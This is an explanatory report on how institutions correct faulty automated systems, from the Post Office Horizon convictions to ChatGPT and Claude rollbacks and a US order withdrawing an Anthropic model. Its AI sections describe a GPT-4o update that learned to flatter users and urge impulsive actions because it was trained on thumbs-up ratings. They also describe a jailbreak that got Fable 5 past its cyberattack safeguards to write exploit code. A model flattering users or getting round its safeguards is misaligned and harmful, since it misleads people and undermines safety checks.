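Having pleaded guilty probably kept some people from appealing. Someone who had admitted entering a false cash figure might have believed that the conviction was correct, without realising that a bug had created the shortfall they were trying to hide. Others had already suffered local abuse, isolation, bankruptcy or mental illness, witnesses said, and some had moved away. An appeal meant reopening the worst period of their lives in front of the same justice system that had believed the Post Office. The prosecutions went back to 2000, and some of those convicted had died.

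Compensation was also uncertain at first. In July 2021 the government announced interim payments of up to £100,000 for people whose convictions had been quashed, but it did not offer a fixed sum of £600,000 until September 2023.

### What the 2024 Act covered

In January 2024 the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* made the scandal a national issue, and calls for Parliament to act grew louder. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* came into force on 24 May. It quashed every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met these conditions:

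1. The alleged offence took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
2. It was theft, fraud, false accounting or a related offence.
3. The person ran or worked in a post office at the time, paid or unpaid, and the alleged offence was connected with that work.
4. The branch was using Horizon.
5. The Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had brought the case, or in Northern Ireland the state prosecutor or the police.
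6. The Court of Appeal had not already considered the conviction.

Nothing on this list requires the case to have involved Horizon's figures, so someone filmed taking cash from the till of a branch that used Horizon would qualify.

The Act treats these people as if a court had quashed their convictions on appeal. They did not have to apply, and the Act quashed the convictions before officials had identified everyone affected. In July 2024, ministers said that letters would go out shortly and that anyone who did not get one could still come forward, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 30th July 2024* (2024).

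By July 2026, 540 people had received a first payment from the convictions scheme. Up to 40 of them had won in court, and Parliament had cleared the other 500 or so. If somewhat under 900 convictions remained after the court appeals, more than half of the people Parliament cleared have claimed. By comparison, roughly one in nine people had cleared their names through the courts. Some of those who have not claimed may not know they are eligible.

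The conditions also left people out:

- **People whose appeals had failed.** Under section 3 of the Act, they can appeal again, but Parliament did not clear them. Someone who had never appealed was therefore better off than someone who had tried and lost.
- **People prosecuted by other bodies.** The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for alleged benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes the slow progress of its reviews of these cases.
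- **Users of Capture.** Some branches used this accounting software before Horizon. A separate compensation scheme for them opened in October 2025.
- **Scottish postmasters, briefly.** Post Office Scandal's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law*, a post on a journalist's website, called their exclusion arbitrary. Three weeks later, the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* quashed convictions there.

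### Judicial independence and the guilty

The constitutional objection is that courts decide who is guilty, and a parliament that can overturn convictions it dislikes could do so for worse reasons. The official notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* call the measure "unprecedented and wholly exceptional" and state that it sets no constitutional precedent. That assurance offers little protection, because the notes can't stop a later Parliament from doing the same thing.

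The government's better reply is that officials can apply the conditions as drafted without exercising any judgement, so no minister or civil servant decides whether a particular person deserves to be cleared. Parliament also avoided directly overruling the Court of Appeal by leaving out cases that the court had considered.

But conditions that can be applied without judgement cannot separate the innocent from the guilty. Parliament could have adopted the test from *Hamilton* and quashed only those convictions in which Horizon's figures had been essential to the prosecution. Somebody would then have had to read and assess every file, many of them about 20 years old. To avoid this, the government accepted that some guilty people would have their convictions quashed too.

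The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If an uncorrected wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as clearing a guilty person, and appeals correct 11% of the errors, then under the break-even condition in the first section, quashing every conviction is better once about 10% of them are wrong. The 93% success rate in *Hamilton* may overstate the share of all convictions that were wrong, because a review commission had referred those cases as promising. But that share would have to be below about 10% for the Act to fail this test.

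Blackstone's ratio may also be too low here. Most of those convicted had long since completed their sentences, so quashing the convictions freed few, if any, thieves. The harm to innocent people was sometimes extreme. The families of 13 people who killed themselves attribute the deaths to Horizon's false shortfalls, and Williams considers this a real possibility, though he could not make a definite finding.

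The main harm in clearing a guilty person is now financial, because that person could claim compensation. Anyone claiming a first payment of £200,000 must sign a "fraud safeguard statement", according to the government's guidance, *Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme (HCRS)* (2024). When ministers announced the plan, they said that claimants would have to declare that they had not committed the offence, and that anyone who declared this falsely could be prosecuted for fraud.

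The threat of prosecution may deter some guilty people from claiming, which could also help explain why the number of claims is well below the number of quashed convictions. But the threat is weak against anyone willing to lie, because the authorities would have to prove an old theft without relying on Horizon. If one in ten of the roughly 500 claimants had stolen money, paying those 50 or so people £600,000 each would cost about £30 million. Requiring a signature protects only the compensation budget, because the conviction is quashed whether or not the person signs.

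### A fixed sum or an assessment

By 31 July 2026 about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants. Nearly all of it came through three schemes that are still paying claims:

| Scheme | Who it is for | Fixed payment | Paid so far | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Postmasters outside the group action who suffered shortfalls | £75,000 | £1,026 million | 12,260 of 14,609 |
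| Group Litigation Order scheme | Members of the group action without convictions | £75,000 | £235 million | 457 of 492 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People with quashed convictions | £600,000 | £319 million | 505 of 535 |

An earlier scheme for people cleared by the courts paid £68 million before it closed in 2025, and appeals against shortfall awards have added £17 million.

Claimants can ask for an individual assessment instead of the fixed payment, but fixed payments are far cheaper to administer. By spring 2025, about half of those settling in the group-action scheme had chosen assessment. The department had paid one law firm £4.7 million for work on that scheme, which had paid claimants £160 million. The same firm had received only about £152,000 for the convictions scheme, which had paid claimants £229 million. Everyone who had settled in that scheme had taken the fixed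 sum. These figures leave out the claimants' own legal fees, which the department also pays in both schemes.

Claimants originally had to choose at the start between a fixed sum of £75,000 and an individual assessment, and those who chose assessment could not go back. The Post Office argued that many more people would ask for an assessment if they could still take the £75,000, since they would have nothing to lose. Williams thought the rule too harsh and recommended letting people return to the fixed sum for three months after their first assessed offer. The convictions scheme now allows this, according to the current *Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme (HCRS)* guidance. This is more lenient than the Dutch rule, which allows no return to the standard offer.

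Williams was angrier that the shortfall scheme, which had by far the most claimants, was the only one in which the government didn't pay for legal advice before claimants made this choice. Only about 12% of survey respondents had taken legal advice at any stage of preparing their first claim. Williams recommended that the government pay for it in the shortfall scheme too.

### Windfalls in the shortfall scheme

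The £75,000 payment became available in the shortfall scheme in 2024, after 2,424 claimants had settled. About 1,800 of them had accepted less than that and became entitled to a top-up. Williams thought it was true to some extent both that the first offers had been too low and that the new payment was far more than many people had lost. He leaned towards the view that many had now received more than they were entitled to.

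The payment data support him. Top-ups have cost about £120 million, or roughly £67,000 each if all 1,800 people received one. Their original settlements would then have averaged only about £8,000. Some were surely too low, because few claimants had a lawyer and the Post Office published no guidance on claiming for later losses until four months after the scheme opened. But the top-ups over-corrected unless the typical claim was worth about nine times what the claimant accepted.

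Claims then rose sharply. The scheme had 2,417 eligible claims from its first round in 2020, and 14,609 by July 2026. The Post Office had encouraged people to apply, and Williams doubted that thousands of them would have waited four years if they had lost close to £75,000. Every applicant still had to show that Horizon had caused them a shortfall. The scheme closed to new applicants on 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*.

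These payments do not directly reduce what people with larger losses receive, because the government has not capped the total the way the Robodebt settlement did. Williams nevertheless feared that the growing bill would make officials less generous in assessing large claims. He recommended that assessors award what a court would, at the top of the appropriate range, and depart from the usual legal rules where fairness required it. The government accepted that assessors in every scheme should apply this standard, according to the *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)*.

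### Delay

The Post Office expected a few hundred claims when it opened the shortfall scheme in May 2020, but it received about 12 times as many. It could not afford to pay them and made no offers until the government agreed to provide the money in March 2021. Ministers then added separate schemes as each new group became eligible. Williams found that running several schemes caused very substantial delays, but by the time he considered merging them, in January 2023, he thought that starting again would make matters worse. He recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes, so that the government would not have to set one up after each scandal.

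The Inquiry has not yet published further findings on compensation. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes of the Inquiry's report, including one on events since the group action, were still some months away.

Many of the people who cleared their names in court are also still waiting for a full settlement. In June 2025, 40 of their claims moved into the convictions scheme because the old scheme had not fully settled them. By the end of July 2026, more than five years after *Hamilton*, six of the 40 had settled.

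## Withdrawn updates to ChatGPT and Claude

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT without needing a court or parliament to intervene. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, and completed the rollback about 24 hours later.

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

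### How the reward signals combined

To update a model, OpenAI gives it prompts, rates its answers with a set of *reward signals*, and adjusts it so that highly rated answers become more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

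An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Signals based on what users like score the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on what users like | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
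| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Suppose one change raises a flattering answer's score by 10% and another raises it by 20%. The honest answer still scores higher when OpenAI tests either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when both are applied, so training makes flattery more likely. Stronger training makes this worse because, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains, more pressure towards high-reward answers moves a model further from its original behaviour.

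### The tests that missed it

The results of OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users, and none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. The checks in the Horizon prosecutions had a similar weakness, because they all relied on the same figures.

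OpenAI says that some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported a much clearer warning. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the version too sycophantic, but managers approved it because users returned to it more often.

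If the newspaper is right, OpenAI had found the fault before the release, and the failure was in how it decided to release the update. In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison thought this was the biggest mistake (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such doubts, even when the numbers look good.

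### What the rollback left in place

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. The full rollback began the next day and took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in use. According to The Decoder, OpenAI returned to the March version, which also had sycophancy problems. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when the company's leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with the chatbot.

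The rollback also did nothing for anyone who had already quit a job or broken with a relative on the model's encouragement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the April version as endorsing harmful ideas. Even if only one in 100,000 weekly users did something seriously damaging because of a bad answer, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI's two accounts describe changes to training, testing and communication, but no attempt to find or contact anyone who might have acted on such advice. A company can avoid this problem only by stopping a release before deployment, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

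### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a different kind of failure that August. The models themselves had not changed, but the software that runs them had. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | From 4 September |
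| A wrong setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25–26 August | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, had degraded quality for 56.5 hours before the company rolled back the new serving software, according to the status notice Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The first fault lasted much longer. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to another model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

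Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its doubt was reasonable, since Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The reports also contradicted one another. A user sent to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had constant trouble while others saw none. If a fault had instead hit 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sent 50 would have had about a one in three chance of meeting it, and a single poor answer would have proved little.

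Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. By late August, complaints were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation. Engineers traced the problems to particular software changes and worked out how much traffic each had affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message routed to the wrong type of server. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

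Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. Undoing a recent software change has few drawbacks, so under the break-even condition in the first section, even a very small probability of error justifies it.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next episode lasted longer and did more damage to users' trust. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces it to three changes to the product:

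| Change | Introduced | Reversed | Days in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| New instructions to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company told users about the new default and let them change it back, but most did not.

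The second was a programming error. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept editing code without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster. It had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

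The most detailed complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. VentureBeat reports that she analysed 6,852 files recording Claude Code sessions and concluded that she could no longer trust the tool with complex engineering.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her for the analysis but disputed part of it. Writing as bcherny on a programmers' forum, he said that one setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. By mid-April many users suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude on purpose to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the lower default but denied that motive. The evidence about its motives comes mainly from Anthropic itself. A week later the company's own investigation confirmed that the product had got worse. Willison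 (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

The third change shows why one person's experience can't easily settle such disputes. Anthropic had tested the shorter answers internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. It then removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A user whose success rate fell from 80% to 77% would need to try nearly 3,000 tasks with each version to detect the change reliably by the usual statistical standards.

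On 23 April Anthropic compensated all subscribers by resetting their usage limits, without requiring a claim or proof. The reset was worth most to people who had just used up their allowance, whether or not the faults had affected them. It didn't make up for hours spent repairing bad code, and it did nothing for anyone whose subscription had already ended. Fortune (2026) reports that several users had cancelled theirs, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies.

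OpenAI used the same remedy in November 2026 after a mistake in customers' favour, when it undercounted usage during the first week of its GPT-6.2 models. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not charge people for the difference and also gave paying subscribers a reset. A company has little reason to work out who deserves compensation when compensating too many customers takes only some computing time.

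### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can do harm. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, to replace an older product rather than to correct a fault. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and people had built habits and businesses around it. The April update lasted only five days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it.

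*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the protest that followed. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

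Within days, by 11 August, OpenAI had reinstated GPT-4o for paying users amid cancelled subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. GPT-5 remained the default. Offering GPT-4o as an option helped many of those who missed it without taking GPT-5 from everyone else, but it excluded people who did not pay.

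The strength of the protest is a poor measure of how much the model helped people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to the model as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Yet many objections had nothing to do with affection. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) classified a much larger set of posts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

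On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, which would take effect on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more of the warmth users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. The percentage may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

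Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, in chatbots they had customised, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else's old conversations moved to newer models. Wu found that protest posts peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

### Why there is hardly anything to appeal

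A Robodebt claimant had a letter stating a sum, and an exam pupil had a grade, but someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot has no formal decision that a reviewer could overturn. Job applicants rejected by an employer using Claude can contest the employer's decision, whereas a person who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a marriage makes that decision themselves.

Users can press a thumbs-down button or send a report, and the company may use this feedback to find a fault. Neither is an appeal, because the company does not have to reconsider the case or fix anything. Asking the chatbot again is not an appeal either, since the same model answers again.

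People also need to know that something has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it gave little detail in its release notes. A user who received unusually warm encouragement that weekend had no reason to attribute it to a software update.

Sycophancy is especially hard for users to notice because the faulty answer is one they want to hear. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a model that always echoed users' beliefs with one that corrected their mistakes, and found that the sycophantic model misled novices in problem-solving tasks. Some of the people the April update harmed may have given it a thumbs-up. In the first section's formula, the appeal rate for such errors is close to zero, and the feedback that does arrive can favor the faulty answers.

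The company is also poorly placed to review cases itself. HMRC did this from its own payment and payroll records, whereas an AI company may hold the conversations but does not know what people did afterwards. One user may have enjoyed flattery about a poem while another abandoned medical treatment, and only the second needs help. Finding that person would mean searching very private conversations, which many users would reasonably oppose.

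### Days instead of years

The AI companies corrected their systems much faster than most of the public bodies did:

| Case | Time from the start of the fault until the organisation stopped it |
|---|---|
| England's 2020 A-level grades | 4 days from results day |
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days |
| Claude Code, longest-lasting change | 34 days |
| British child benefit | Between 2 and 3 months |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | 22 months |
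| Robodebt | More than 4 years |

The comparison makes the companies look better than they should, because stopping a system is only one of the four tasks in the first section. Australia also refunded the debts and paid compensation, which took years longer. OpenAI and Anthropic finished quickly partly because they attempted little of that work.

Still, it took more than four years just to stop Robodebt. One reason is that official decisions, like the Horizon convictions, remain in force until someone with authority cancels them. A chatbot's answer has no legal force, so OpenAI could replace the model without first dealing with millions of old conversations.

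Both companies could also reverse their changes quickly because OpenAI still had the previous GPT-4o and Anthropic could restore an earlier setting or piece of code. Similarly, England's exam boards were fast because they already held the teachers' grades. Customers may not be able to return to an earlier version themselves. Software developers could use the later GPT-4o through a service that always supplied the current version, until OpenAI removed that service in February 2026. Wu notes that OpenAI has not published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o, and the newest fixed copy available dates from November 2024.

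The companies also had more incentive to withdraw their updates than the Australian government had to end Robodebt. No government ordered the withdrawals, but dissatisfied subscribers could leave for a competitor, and each rollback cost little. Australian welfare claimants had no other provider to turn to, and ending Robodebt was expensive for the government.

Commercial pressure works best when customers dislike the fault. Programmers complained loudly when Claude Code got worse, but users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the sycophantic model and came back to it more often. OpenAI withdrew the April version within days because public ridicule had made it embarrassing. It restored the March version, which was less flattering but had shown signs of trouble weeks earlier.

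## Legal powers to order correction or withdrawal

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to withdraw the faulty updates to their chatbots, but Anthropic has also withdrawn models because of a government order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone worldwide. The government was concerned about a security weakness, so the case is evidence about the process of an ordered withdrawal and the losses it causes, but offers little evidence about how to repair thousands of wrong decisions.

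### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

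Amazon contacted officials on Thursday evening. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

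The order required a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, in any country. It also applied to people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover.

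On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

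### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic's older models kept running throughout, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it as people had on GPT-4o. A government could hardly have chosen a less disruptive time to withdraw a widely released model.

The loss of access to Fable 5 still did some damage. A British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model. Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable. This is a litigant's claim, and Legion had used the model for three days at most, but a small company can quickly build its plans around a new model.

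The effect on trust will probably last longer. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes European politicians calling for AI systems that a foreign government cannot switch off. Anthropic warned investors in its share sale prospectus that the government could take similar actions again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

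### The arguments over the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. By his account, the order was a reluctant last resort. An official also told Axios that no other model on the market matched Mythos, which would make a flaw in its safeguards more dangerous than the same flaw in another model. Even a small chance that a jailbreak would enable serious attacks could justify a pause of a few weeks.

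The main factual dispute is whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker, who could have used a model that was still on sale. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. She was not wholly independent, because Anthropic had given her the report, but Anthropic's claim about the other models is specific enough for others to check.

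Officials may have had other evidence. Nolan cites a report that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Critics objected even more to how the government decided. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that the government had no trusted procedure for checking a claim like Amazon's, so the system depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". The policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned that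 unexplained orders would make companies delay new models (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026).

Rasser wants an independent agency that would match the remedy to the problem:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people misusing the model | Narrower access, conditions on use and more logging |
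| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the company fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In urgent cases, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish written findings. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. In June, Anthropic would have placed Amazon's jailbreak in the first row and Sacks would have placed it near the bottom. The table could not have settled their disagreement, but the agency would have had to settle it with evidence and give reasons.

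Seventy-two hours is short for a technical review. Rasser replies that the agency would already have tested the model before release and would only need to check one new claim against those results.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

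Bloomberg later published the letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in it. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, yet it restricted all foreign nationals. It also treated use of the model as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work.

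The government's best reply is to point to *distillation*, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat sharing that version as a release.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers whether some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. If they are, that would support blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters did not work. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing rules did not cover it.

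These doubts matter even if the order was right, because a company confident of winning in court could refuse to obey the next one, possibly when the danger is greater.

### How a vehicle recall works

American law has had a procedure for faulty cars since 1966. Normally the manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists and then has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If the manufacturer refuses to declare a defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear the company's case, make its own finding and order a recall, which the company can challenge in court.

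The robotaxi company Waymo used this procedure in December 2025. Some of its driverless cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, complained, and NHTSA demanded details. Waymo then announced what it called a voluntary software recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). "Voluntary" means only that the company acted before NHTSA ordered it to. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a later Waymo recall, over closed motorway lanes, it still described the recall as conducted "pursuant to Federal law".

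A recall covers every vehicle with the defect, including those whose owners have noticed nothing. The manufacturer identifies the vehicles from its own records, writes to the owners and pays for the repair. Owners of ordinary cars still have to take them to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owned all the affected cars and could update them itself, so the cars already had the new software when it filed its report on 10 December. Nobody had to register for the update, whereas Robodebt's victims had to register for the second settlement.

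NHTSA requires manufacturers to report each quarter, usually for six quarters, how many vehicles they have repaired. It can also investigate whether the repair works, since a car can receive the update and still pass school buses illegally. Austin's school district counted five more of these violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. People watching the cars on the road therefore provided better evidence than the number of cars updated.

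### European law, remedy by remedy

The European Union divides its remedies among several laws, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Representative Actions Directive and the AI Act. The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

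| Remedy | Source | Who starts it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of a fully automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Since May 2018 |
| Explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Since August 2026 on paper, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |
| Compensation or an order to stop, for a group of consumers | Representative Actions Directive | A designated body | Since June 2023 |
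| Correction, withdrawal or recall by the provider | AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Correction, withdrawal or recall on an authority's order | AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | Since August 2026, but only for duties already in force |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Since August 2026 |

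Article 22 of the GDPR gives people rights over decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations can try to avoid it by saying that a member of staff was involved in the decision, as Gothenburg did in court. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

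Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but not a right to a new decision. It covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking exams, choosing job applicants, scoring credit, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. The amendment did not change Article 86 but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right probably has little effect yet.

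The AI Act would also miss some of the worst cases. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It would probably exclude Robodebt's income averaging and Michigan's logic trees, though it would cover the Dutch risk-scoring model, which was trained on past applications. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to any fully automated decision about a person, however simple the software.

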